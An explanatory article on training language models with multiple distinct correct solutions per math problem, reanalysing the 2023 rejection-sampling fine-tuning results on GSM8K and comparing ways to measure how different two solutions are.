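# Training on many distinct correct solutions per problem in reasoning fine-tuning

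## Fine-tuning on sampled correct solutions

Large language models learn to solve mathematics problems partly by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers further train a pretrained model to predict given texts token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. For reasoning, each text is a problem followed by a solution, which consists of the full written reasoning and the final answer. People wrote the solutions in early datasets, but now a model usually writes them. Because a model can attempt the same problem many times, one problem can have many correct solutions.

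Suppose a babysitter, Weng, earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. One solution finds her pay per minute, 12/60 = 0.20 dollars, and multiplies it by 50 to get 10 dollars. Another converts 50 minutes to five sixths of an hour and multiplies that by 12, which also gives 10 dollars. A developer could train a model on both solutions or on two copies of the first, and the two training sets would be about the same size. Comparing the resulting models would test whether variety itself helps or whether any gain from extra solutions comes only from having more text to train on, in which case developers would not need to look for variety.

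### The pipeline

Weng's problem comes from GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The other dataset that recurs in this literature is MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems, each with a worked solution and a final answer in a marked box. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, and the language models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems.

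In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues applied the method to GSM8K and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned a base model, such as Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on the 7,473 human-written solutions in the GSM8K training set. They then sampled k = 100 solutions to each training problem from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7.

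Temperature controls how much chance enters the writing. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and it picks token i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so a hundred attempts would yield one solution a hundred times over. Sampling many solutions therefore only makes sense at a temperature well above zero, and the price is that more of the attempts go wrong.

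A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the known answer. Even in mathematics, this comparison has to allow for different ways of writing the same answer. Under the MATH dataset's rules, spaces don't matter, units are optional, and 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same number. Yuan and colleagues also recomputed every calculation in Python and discarded solutions with arithmetic errors. Here and in most of the literature, a "correct solution" is one that passes whatever check the experimenters used.

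*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) states the filtering rule formally: for a problem x, a teacher model generates K solutions $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and only those with correct final answers are kept to train a student model. It also points out that this rule discards information about how a model fails. A model may rarely fail on some problems but give a different wrong answer each time, while on others it fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer. The student gets none of this information because it trains only on the correct solutions.

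Many of the remaining solutions are near-copies, so the next step is deduplication, which keeps one or a few solutions from each group treated as the same. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct sequence of calculations. *ReThinker* (2026), a pipeline for scientific reasoning, removes redundant solutions after its correctness check, with the stated aim of avoiding overfitting on frequent patterns.

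Finally, Yuan and colleagues returned to the original base model and fine-tuned it on the human-written solutions plus the surviving samples, with each problem-solution pair as a separate training example. The teacher and student were two versions of the same model. In other work, the teacher is a different and much stronger model.

Keeping many solutions per problem is optional in this pipeline. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) sampled several responses per question from two strong teachers, checked them all, and kept only the shortest correct one to reduce verbosity.

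### One attempt and many attempts

The experiments use two measures of success. Pass@1 is average accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems and each of two models makes ten attempts at each. Model A gets one problem right all ten times and the other never. Model B gets each problem right four times out of ten. On pass@1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4. Now allow five attempts. A still scores 0.5, since no number of tries helps it with the problem it cannot do. For B, the chance that five attempts drawn from its ten contain no correct one is $\binom{6}{5}/\binom{10}{5} = 6/252$, or about 0.02, so its pass@5 is about 0.98. The general formula for a problem with c correct solutions among n samples is

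$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. It comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who used it with 200 samples per programming problem. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because pass@k rewards a varied set of attempts and ignores how many of them fail.

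A model's accuracy on one guess (pass@1) and its success rate with many guesses can move in opposite directions within one training run. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 epochs (passes through the data), its pass@1 kept rising slowly, while its success rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, with the model covering less and less of the space of possible solutions. An experiment on varied training data that reports only pass@1 can therefore miss an effect on the range of solutions a model can produce.

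A problem contributes sampled solutions only if at least one of the teacher's k attempts at it succeeds, so the teacher's pass@k on the training problems is the share of those problems that contribute any.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking the final answer is easy but can miss mistakes in the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues already noted that some solutions, usually called false positives, reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

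The training samples that Yuan and colleagues print include two clear cases of faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Both are solutions to a problem about a German class with 8 students. Another 8 people become interested, a quarter of these drop out, and 2 more students leave in frustration, which leaves 8 + 8 − 2 − 2 = 12. After several further changes, the answer is 19. One solution subtracts a quarter of all 16 students instead of a quarter of the newcomers, then forgets the 2 who left. These errors cancel to give 12, and the remaining steps are correct. The other solution gets 10 students instead of 12, but later adds 10 students without justification, which restores the correct running total. Every individual calculation in both solutions is correct, so they pass the Python check. The mistakes also help them survive deduplication, because odd steps produce an unusual list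 of calculations, which counts as distinct.

Later work has classified such cases. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, on a question that asks only for the absolute value of x. It also describes "miracle steps", in which the correct expression appears without explanation after confused working. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds an answer with no intermediate calculation and a solution that assumes three values of a function without justification. It also reports that general-purpose models had a markedly higher rate of false positives than mathematical ones on the AIME, a hard American competition. The reliability of an answer check therefore depends on the teacher and on the difficulty of the problems.

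Some developers add a second filter. The pipeline for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, uses another language model to score each solution for coherence and repetition. It also favours problems on which the sampled answers agree, on the theory that agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a correct final answer is not enough for choosing training data, and that selecting for relevant and coherent steps improves results further. It also cites work in which leaving in some erroneous steps may have helped models learn to check themselves and backtrack, though this presumably depends on whether the solution goes on to correct the error.

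### From STaR to long chains of thought

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates RFT. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. The model attempted each problem once, by greedy decoding, and they kept the reasoning if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and left the hint out of the training text. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning that reached a right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained to state answers without reasoning.

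STaR used at most one solution per problem in each round. Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing the hints with extra samples at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, but the resulting models were consistently worse than models trained with neither. They argued that sampling at higher temperatures produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and that training on bad reasoning prevented generalization. A year later, Yuan and colleagues took 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7 and reported gains for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They credited the gains to the number of distinct solutions.

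Both findings may be right, because the teachers were very different. GPT-J solved about 3% of GSM8K when shown a few worked examples, whereas LLaMA-7B solved 35.9% after training on the human-written solutions. A better model probably reaches a smaller share of its correct answers by luck. Yuan and colleagues also filtered out solutions with faulty arithmetic. However, the two set-ups differ in too many ways for this comparison to explain the conflicting findings conclusively.

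Since 2025 the teacher has usually been a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought, trying and checking ideas and sometimes abandoning them to start again. The generated solutions in the 2023 work averaged about 130 tokens, whereas the lengths of the 1,000 solutions behind *Hint Tuning* (2026) had a standard deviation of about 36,000 tokens. Researchers still sample several solutions per problem. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) drew several responses per question from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ended up with 105,000 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and 330,000 at 1.0.

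A student model trained on long solutions learns reasoning habits as well as methods. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), a Qwen3-8B student trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 picked up R1's tendency to branch frequently into new approaches, which may have kept it from reaching correct answers. Yu and colleagues write that developers commonly follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

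### Three quantities

The size of a training set, or its solution budget, is the number of problem-solution pairs it contains. Training sets with the same budget can differ in how many problems they have, how many correct solutions each problem has, and how many of those solutions are distinct under a stated criterion.

In the 2023 work, LLaMA-7B produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem from 100 attempts, but only 5.25 that differed in their calculations. Over 7,473 problems, that makes roughly 398,000 correct solutions and 39,000 distinct ones. The two counts don't always rise together. The larger LLaMA-33B produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem but only 2.78 distinct ones. Many papers report only one of these counts. *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the mathematics part of an Indian engineering entrance examination, trained on about 350,000 verified solutions to about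 100,000 questions, from four attempts at each. That is an average of 3.5 correct solutions per question, which doesn't measure how many are distinct.

Suppose a developer is limited to 12,000 problem-solution pairs. These could cover 12,000 problems with one solution each, 3,000 problems with four distinct solutions each, or 3,000 problems with one solution repeated four times. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of distinctness. Comparing the first two shows whether a new solution to an old problem helps as much as a new problem.

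Few experiments are this well controlled. *Hint Tuning* compares training on all 1,000 of its solutions, right and wrong, with training on the 421 that ended in a correct answer, and argues from the result that incorrect attempts still teach useful reasoning. That may be true, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness. The filter also cut the training set by more than half, removing mainly long, exploratory solutions to hard problems, and reduced the standard deviation of solution length to about 8,000 tokens.

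Raising k, the number of attempts per problem, similarly yields more correct solutions and more distinct ones. It also adds harder problems that the teacher solves only occasionally, unless every problem already has a solution from another source. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of problems fixed by always including the human-written solutions, but the numbers of correct and distinct solutions still rose together with k. A better score at k = 100 than at k = 3 could therefore come from either increase.

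## The 2023 experiment on distinct reasoning paths

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the key factor in rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the number of distinct solutions. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had already used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to write several distinct solutions to each question. They reported that training much smaller models on these solutions raised accuracy substantially. Yuan and colleagues added a control training set, with many more solutions but no more distinct ones, to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

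The method has since become routine. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes rejection sampling as common in supervised fine-tuning and cites the 2023 paper, but samples only one solution per problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, chose 16 answers per question for its final dataset.

In the 2023 work, two solutions were distinct if their equation lists, or sequences of calculations, differed. Rewording a solution therefore did not make it distinct, but writing 4 + 3 instead of 3 + 4 did.

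### Results on GSM8K

Yuan and colleagues compared four training sets on LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first contained only GSM8K's 7,473 human-written solutions. For the second, they added the model's own samples from 100 attempts per problem, keeping one solution per equation list. For the third, they kept every correct sample. For the fourth, they pooled the samples from all four models and again kept one solution per equation list. They trained for three epochs each time and measured accuracy on one greedy attempt at each test question.

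| Training set | Problem-solution pairs | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions only (SFT) | 7,473 | 35.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| Own samples, deduplicated | about 47,000 | 41.7% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 54.8% |
| Own samples, not deduplicated | about 400,000 | 43.6% | 46.7% | 46.9% | 53.7% |
| Samples from four models, deduplicated | 104,000 | 49.3% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 55.4% |

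Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists only 1,319 test questions, so some of the smaller gaps in this table may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For LLaMA-7B's score of 41.7%, this comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the other scores in the table have almost the same error. If two models had been tested on different questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be √2 times as large, or about 1.9 points. Here they answered the same questions, and models tend to get the same questions wrong, which removes some of the chance variation in the gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of a gap on a shared test is about the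 same as that of a single score. By that rule, a gap must reach about 2.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These formulas leave out the variation between training runs. Repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples among other things, produces a slightly different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was about twice as large as the usual error from sampling test questions. It was smaller in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), where three runs of a common fine-tuning method on GSM8K scored within 1.5 points of each other. But in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), two runs of rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 60.1% and 55.7% on the same group of problems. Yuan and colleagues report one score per setting, so a gap of two or three points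 in their results is weak evidence on its own.

Training on a model's own deduplicated samples raised accuracy over SFT by more than that, between 4.8 and 6.1 points in all four models.

The larger sets also meant longer training, which could account for these gains. With three epochs and 128 examples per update, SFT took about 175 updates, compared with about 1,100 for the deduplicated set and more than 9,000 for the undeduplicated one. Another experiment in the paper suggests that extra updates alone would not have helped much. Yuan and colleagues trained seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on fractions of the human-written solutions, for either three epochs or enough epochs to match the number of updates on the full set. A quarter of the solutions required 12 epochs to match, which is much like training for three epochs on four copies of each solution.

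All seven models did worse with 12 epochs than with three. LLaMA-7B scored 21.6% instead of 22.7%, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 46.9% instead of 57.8%. The same was true when the models trained on half of the solutions, but results were mixed for smaller fractions. Exact repetition therefore didn't help in most of these runs. The paper's results don't include the direct control, which would have been 1,100 updates on the full set of human-written solutions.

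### Many more solutions, but no more distinct ones

The sets of 47,000 and 400,000 solutions contain the same distinct equation lists. The larger set adds about 350,000 solutions that repeat calculations from the smaller one in different words. If the sheer number of solutions mattered, the larger set should have produced clearly better models.

An eightfold increase in solutions that only reworded existing calculations had no measurable benefit overall, and it took more than eight times as many updates. LLaMA-7B scored 1.9 points higher with the reworded copies, but the other three models scored 0.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points lower. None of these gaps is statistically significant by Wang's rule, and on average the models scored about half a point higher with the deduplicated sets. By contrast, the same four models gained between 4.7 and 7.0 points when they were trained on all of the human-written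 problems in the training set instead of half.

This is the strongest part of the 2023 evidence, and it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Deduplication also changes how much weight each problem gets. Without deduplication, a problem the model solves on all 100 attempts contributes 100 solutions, and one it solves three times contributes three. After deduplication, the easy problem might also contribute only two or three. Any small advantage for deduplicated data could come from this more even balance between easy and hard problems.

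The comparison also does not show whether distinct solutions help. If the models had already learned all they could from these 7,473 problems, neither copies nor further distinct solutions would add anything. Testing whether distinctness helps requires comparing sets of equal size.

### The same number of solutions, but more distinct ones

Yuan and colleagues report results in their appendix that allow a rough version of this comparison for LLaMA-7B, though they did not set it up deliberately. They trained the model on fractions of the undeduplicated set, from 1/32 to 1/2, and on deduplicated sets made with different numbers of attempts per problem. Some of the sets are close in size.

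| Fraction of undeduplicated set | Approximate pairs | Accuracy | Deduplicated set of similar size | Approximate pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 12,500 | 37.5% | 1 attempt per problem | 12,000 | 37.6% |
| 1/16 | 25,000 | 38.3% | 12 attempts per problem | 22,000 | 41.6% |
| 1/8 | 50,000 | 41.1% | 100 attempts per problem | 47,000 | 41.7% |
| 1/4 | 100,000 | 41.2% | Samples from four models | 104,000 | 49.3% |

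The deduplicated set scores higher in every comparison, but the size of the gap varies widely. At around 12,000 and 50,000 pairs the gaps are negligible. At around 25,000 pairs the gap is 3.3 points in favour of a slightly smaller deduplicated set. Using the set from 25 attempts instead, which has about 28,000 pairs, is just as close in size and scored 40.9%, gives a gap of 2.6 points. The only very large gap is in the last row, where the deduplicated solutions come from four models instead of one.

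If distinctness caused these gaps, they should be largest where the two sets differ most in distinctness. We can estimate where that is if we assume the fractions were drawn at random. The paper doesn't specify how they were chosen, but training on the smallest fraction still produced a better model than training on all of the human-written solutions, so that fraction must have covered a wide range of problems.

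One eighth of the undeduplicated set has about 6.7 solutions per problem. LLaMA-7B needed about 12 attempts per problem to produce that many correct solutions, and 12 attempts gave an average of 2.20 distinct ones. The deduplicated set of similar size has 5.25 distinct solutions per problem. More than doubling the number of distinct solutions, with the total roughly constant, coincided with a gain of only 0.6 points.

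By the same reasoning, one sixteenth of the set has about 3.3 solutions per problem, roughly 1.7 of them distinct. The deduplicated set from 12 attempts has 2.20 distinct solutions per problem. This difference is much smaller, yet it coincided with a gain of 3.3 points.

Something else probably contributed to the 3.3-point gap, possibly the loss of hard problems. If the model solved a problem in three of its 100 attempts, the undeduplicated set has four solutions to it, including the human-written one. The chance that a random sixteenth of that set includes at least one of the four is only $1 - (15/16)^4$, or about 23%. The deduplicated sets always include the human-written solution to every problem, so they had better coverage of hard problems as well as more distinct solutions. Chance may also have contributed, since the gap is only just significant by Wang's rule and there was one training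 run on each side.

A proper test would also keep the problems and the teacher the same, as several later studies did.

The results for different numbers of attempts are also uneven. LLaMA-7B scored 41.6% with 12 attempts per problem, 40.9% with 25, 40.7% with 50 and 41.7% with 100. Its accuracy stayed flat while the number of distinct solutions per problem more than doubled. The other three models improved by 1.1 to 2.2 points between 12 and 100 attempts, but each of these gains could be due to chance. Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first 12 attempts. Yuan and colleagues expected diminishing returns because more solutions to the same problems add no new problems. The number of distinct solutions also grows slowly as attempts increase.

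### The model that gained nothing

LLaMA-33B produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 of them were distinct. Training on them gave an accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 54.6% after SFT. Yuan and colleagues said accuracy didn't improve because the solutions had too little variety. They thought the model had overfitted the training problems during SFT, so it mostly reproduced calculations it had memorized.

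But a shortage of distinct solutions is unlikely to be the whole reason LLaMA-33B failed to improve. With 25 attempts per problem, each of the four smaller models produced 2.88 to 2.94 distinct solutions, about as many as LLaMA-33B produced with 100. Training on those sets raised the smaller models' accuracy by 2.6 to 5.0 points over SFT. This suggests that LLaMA-33B's other differences from these models, in size and starting accuracy, also matter.

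Yuan and colleagues sampled from LLaMA-33B again at a temperature of 1.0, which gave slightly fewer correct solutions per problem (82.4) and many more distinct ones (4.77). Training LLaMA-33B on these samples would have been a cleaner test, because it would have changed the number of distinct solutions while keeping the same teacher, student and problems. They give no accuracy for such a run, and say they did not search for the best temperature because sampling from a model this size took too long.

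LLaMA-33B benefited from other models' solutions. Its accuracy rose to 56.5% when it was trained on the merged set from the four smaller models, and to 57.9% when its own samples were added. The larger set averaged 13.65 distinct solutions per problem, and its score was 3.3 points above SFT. This result fits the claim about distinctness better than the original null result does, because the student model is the same in both cases. However, the training set was also about four times as large as the one made from LLaMA-33B's own deduplicated samples, and most of the new solutions came from other models.

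### Merging solutions from several models

All four smaller models reached higher accuracy when trained on the merged set than when trained on their own samples, with or without deduplication. LLaMA-7B improved from 41.7% to 49.3%. Yuan and colleagues credited the gains to the larger number of distinct solutions, which averaged 12.84 per problem in the merged set and a little over five in each model's own samples. The total number of solutions, duplicates included, can't explain the improvement, since LLaMA-7B reached only 43.6% when trained on 400,000 of its own solutions.

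The merged set also changed the source of the solutions. LLaMA-7B was the weakest of the four models after SFT, at 35.9%, while the others scored between 41.6% and 50.0%. Some of its training solutions in the merged set therefore came from stronger models, and these may have had clearer steps or reached the correct answer by luck less often.

The other models' results fit this alternative explanation. Compared with training on their own deduplicated samples, training on the merged set improved accuracy by 2.8 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 3.0 for LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-2-13B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.6 points, even though the merged set increased its number of distinct solutions per problem from 5.29 to 12.84. The added solutions came from weaker models. LLaMA-2-13B had gained 4.8 points from its own samples, so it could still learn from extra solutions.

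There is also some weak evidence against this explanation. LLaMA-33B was a stronger teacher than any of the four, yet adding its samples to the pool changed the smaller models' scores by only −0.7 to +0.9 points. Its samples added less than one distinct solution per problem, and only 6.5% of the equation lists in the enlarged pool came from LLaMA-33B alone, compared with around 15% from each smaller model alone. Such small score changes would be expected if distinctness mattered more than the teacher's strength. But LLaMA-33B added only about 6,000 solutions to a set of 110,000, which could hardly have made much difference under either explanation.

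Training LLaMA-7B on deduplicated samples from LLaMA-2-13B alone would help settle the matter, because the two models produced almost the same number of distinct solutions per problem. The detailed results do not include such a run.

The gains also shrank as the models got stronger. Compared with SFT, the merged set from the four smaller models added 13.4 points for LLaMA-7B, 5.4 for LLaMA-2-13B and 1.9 for LLaMA-33B. The two largest models, LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored 0.3 and 0.9 points lower than after SFT. With LLaMA-33B's samples added to the set, they scored 0.4 and 1.6 points higher, which is within the range of chance. Yuan and colleagues suggested that better-pretrained models have already learned more of the reasoning that fine-tuning could teach them. The paper's clearest gains were in models that could solve about half of GSM8K's grade-school problems or fewer before the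 extra training.

### Variety in the trained models' own solutions

Yuan and colleagues also examined whether the trained models had learned to solve problems in more ways. They sampled 100 solutions to each test question at a temperature of 0.7 and counted the distinct sequences of calculations among the correct ones. Models trained only on the human-written solutions rarely produced more than eight sequences per question, and for many questions all their correct solutions used the same calculations. Models trained on the merged set produced more than ten for more questions, and they also produced more distinct sequences than models trained on their own samples.

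Accuracy explains part of this difference. A model that answers a question correctly 60 times in 100 has more chances to produce different correct calculations than one that succeeds 20 times. Isolating the effect on variety would require comparing the same number of correct solutions from each model.

The paper also reports results for majority voting, in which a model samples 100 solutions to a question and gives the most common final answer. Compared with training on a model's own deduplicated samples, training on the merged set improved majority-vote accuracy by 9.1 points for LLaMA-7B, 6.9 for LLaMA-2-7B, 6.3 for LLaMA-13B and 3.7 for LLaMA-2-13B. Each gain is larger than the same model's gain on a single greedy attempt. The contrast is sharpest for LLaMA-2-13B, which gained only 0.6 points on a single attempt. Varied training solutions may therefore help more when a model has many attempts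 than when it has one, although the merged set's mixture of teachers could also produce this effect.

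## When two correct solutions count as different

Yuan and colleagues counted correct solutions as distinct only if their equation lists differed. By that criterion, only 5.25 of LLaMA-7B's 53.3 correct solutions per problem were distinct. The number would have been close to 53.3 if any change of wording had been enough, and might have been close to one if only a change of mathematical strategy had counted. Researchers have since proposed several other criteria, which give conflicting results even in very simple cases.

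Yuan and colleagues print five solutions to the babysitting problem, in which Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. The solutions contain these calculations:

| Solution | Calculations | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Pay per minute times minutes worked |
| 2 | 12/60 = 0.2, then 50 × 0.2 = 10 | The same, with the factors swapped |
| 3 | 50/60 = 0.8333, then 12 × 0.8333 = 10 | Fraction of an hour times hourly pay |
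| 4 | 12 × 50/60 = 10 | One calculation |
| 5 | 12 × (50/60) = 10 | One calculation, with brackets |

The wording varies too. Solution 1 wrongly gives 0.2 dollars as Weng's pay "an hour", when it is her pay per minute. Solution 3 starts with the fact that an hour has 60 minutes.

### Comparing the text

The most literal criterion treats two solutions as the same only if their texts match exactly. It never merges solutions that differ in substance, but it counts two solutions as different even if they differ only by a comma. By this criterion, all five babysitting solutions are distinct.

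Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Adding two brackets turns Solution 4's calculation into Solution 5's, so their distance is 2. Edit distance can count swapping two factors as a bigger difference than calculating a different quantity. Turning 0.2×50 into 50×0.2 takes 6 changes, while turning 12/60 into 50/60 takes 2, even though 12/60 is pay per minute and 50/60 is a fraction of an hour. When Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates, they used edit distance to choose which wording to keep among solutions with the same equation list.

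Other text measures compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or symbols. With runs of two (bigrams), a common formula is the Jaccard distance,

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where A and B are the sets of bigrams in the two solutions. Solution 4 reads "She earns 12 × 50 / 60 = 10" and Solution 5 reads "Weng earns 12 × (50 / 60) = 10", leaving out currency signs. If each number, symbol and bracket counts as a word, they have 8 and 10 bigrams and share 5, so the distance is 1 − 5/13, or 0.62. Without the brackets in Solution 5 it would be 0.22. Most of the measured difference comes from punctuation that has no effect on the answer.

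Self-BLEU applies the same idea to a whole set of solutions by averaging how much each solution's n-grams overlap with those of the others. Researchers often subtract it from 100 so that a higher score means more variety.

### Comparing the calculations

GSM8K's solutions mark each calculation with double angle brackets. Yuan and colleagues' program extracts these calculations, removes the spaces and joins them in order into one string. Two solutions count as the same only if their strings are identical. The five babysitting solutions are distinct by this criterion as well, and rounding 50/60 to 0.83333 instead of 0.8333 would create a sixth.

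Yuan and colleagues chose to be this strict about order. They also counted 1 + 2 = 3 followed by 3 + 4 = 7 as different from 1 + 4 = 5 followed by 2 + 5 = 7. They believed that a model benefits from learning that such orders are interchangeable, and that this is hard to learn from one solution per problem. They conceded that solutions sampled from a single model can lack logical variety even when their equation lists differ, which was one reason they pooled samples from several models.

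Comparing equation lists can also merge solutions that differ in substance. Correcting "an hour" to "a minute" in Solution 1 would leave its list unchanged, so a sound explanation and a faulty one would count as duplicates. The problem is worse when the reasoning is mostly verbal, because two different proofs with no marked calculations would both have empty lists.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a related score for whole sets of solutions, the number of distinct equations divided by the total number of equations. The five babysitting solutions contain eight equations, and only 12/60 = 0.2 occurs twice, so the score is 7/8. Five solutions that differ only in the order of their factors could score just as high.

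A more abstract method compares the structure of the whole calculation. Replacing each intermediate result with the expression that produced it turns Solution 1 into (12/60) × 50 and Solution 3 into 12 × (50/60). A program can store each expression as a tree, with an operation at each branching point, and ignore the order of factors in a product. Solutions 1 and 2 then have the same tree. Solutions 3 and 5 also match, because it doesn't matter whether the calculation is written on one line or two. Solution 4 matches none of the others, because it multiplies 12 by 50 before dividing.

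One could instead count calculations. Yuan and colleagues point out that Solutions 1 and 2 take two steps while Solutions 4 and 5 take one. The criteria give these verdicts on four of the pairs:

| Criterion | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Equation list | Different | Different | Different | Different |
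| Calculation tree, ignoring factor order | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Number of calculations | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Fully simplified formula | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Comparing solutions by calculation tree and by number of calculations gives opposite results for three of the four pairs. Full simplification is too coarse a test, because all correct formulas for the same quantity reduce to the same expression, so a problem like this could have only one solution.

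The same methods work on solutions written as computer programs. A parser can turn each program into a syntax tree and rename the variables in a standard way, so that programs that differ only in variable names match. However, the comparison would still count a loop and a recursive function that performs the same computation as different, and it requires solutions in a formal language.

### Comparing meaning with embeddings

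An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of difference between vectors u and v is the cosine distance,

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It needs no marked calculations and can tolerate some rewording, but a single vector has to represent everything in a solution, including the topic, the notation and the style.

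This works poorly for long reasoning. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, computed the distances for 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Most fell between 0 and 0.04. In one pair, both solutions found the constant term of a polynomial written as the sum of two products of quadratics. One solution expanded everything and read off the constant. The other multiplied only the constants in each product, 1 by −2 and −1 by 3, and added the results to get −5. The distance between these solutions was 0.015, and more than half of the pairs were farther apart. Two solutions to the same problem share so much content that the choice of method hardly affects the vector.

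### Matching solutions step by step

Ju and colleagues designed Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) to remove this shared detail before comparing solutions. First, a language model, Qwen3-14B, summarises each solution in three to five steps. They prompt the model to leave out particular numbers but be specific about the method. For example, the prompt lists "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" as too concrete, and the model should instead describe combining the individual rates.

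An embedding model then converts each step into a vector. Call the steps of the shorter summary $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and those of the longer one $b_1, \dots, b_n$. For each step in the shorter summary, the algorithm finds the closest step in the longer one and records the cosine distance between them:

$$d_i = \min_{1 \le j \le n} \delta(a_i, b_j)$$

where $\delta(a_i, b_j)$ is the cosine distance between the vectors of the two steps.

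The RPD score is the average of these distances:

$$D(S_A, S_B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

If the three steps of one summary have nearest distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40, for example, the score is 0.25.

The two solutions to the polynomial problem had an RPD score of 0.259, higher than about 87% of pairs. For the babysitting problem, a good summariser would describe Solutions 1 and 2 the same way, as converting hourly pay to pay per minute and then multiplying by the minutes, so their score should be close to zero. Solution 3 converts the time instead of the pay and would probably score higher against either of them. Solution 4 is an awkward case because the prompt requires at least three steps and the solution has only one calculation.

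The matching rule ignores the order of steps. It is also designed to ignore steps in the longer summary that have no counterpart in the shorter one, so that a more detailed account of the same method scores low. But if the longer solution contains everything in the shorter one and then solves the problem again by a second method, the second method adds nothing to the score. Averaging can also hide a decisive difference. If four of five steps match perfectly and the fifth has a distance of 0.4, the score is only 0.08.

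When two summaries have the same number of steps, the algorithm treats the first one as the shorter, so swapping them can change the score. Suppose both steps of summary A resemble the first step of B, and B's second step resembles nothing in A. The score is low if A comes first and higher if B does. Ties are probably common when every summary has three to five steps.

Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 problems. For each problem, each method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and a language model judged whether they used different strategies. Random picks passed this check for 27% of problems, embeddings of the full text for 40%, a language model choosing from summaries for 44%, embeddings of whole summaries for 48%, and RPD for 53%. With 100 problems, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so RPD's lead over full-text embeddings is fairly convincing, but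 its lead over summary embeddings could easily be chance.

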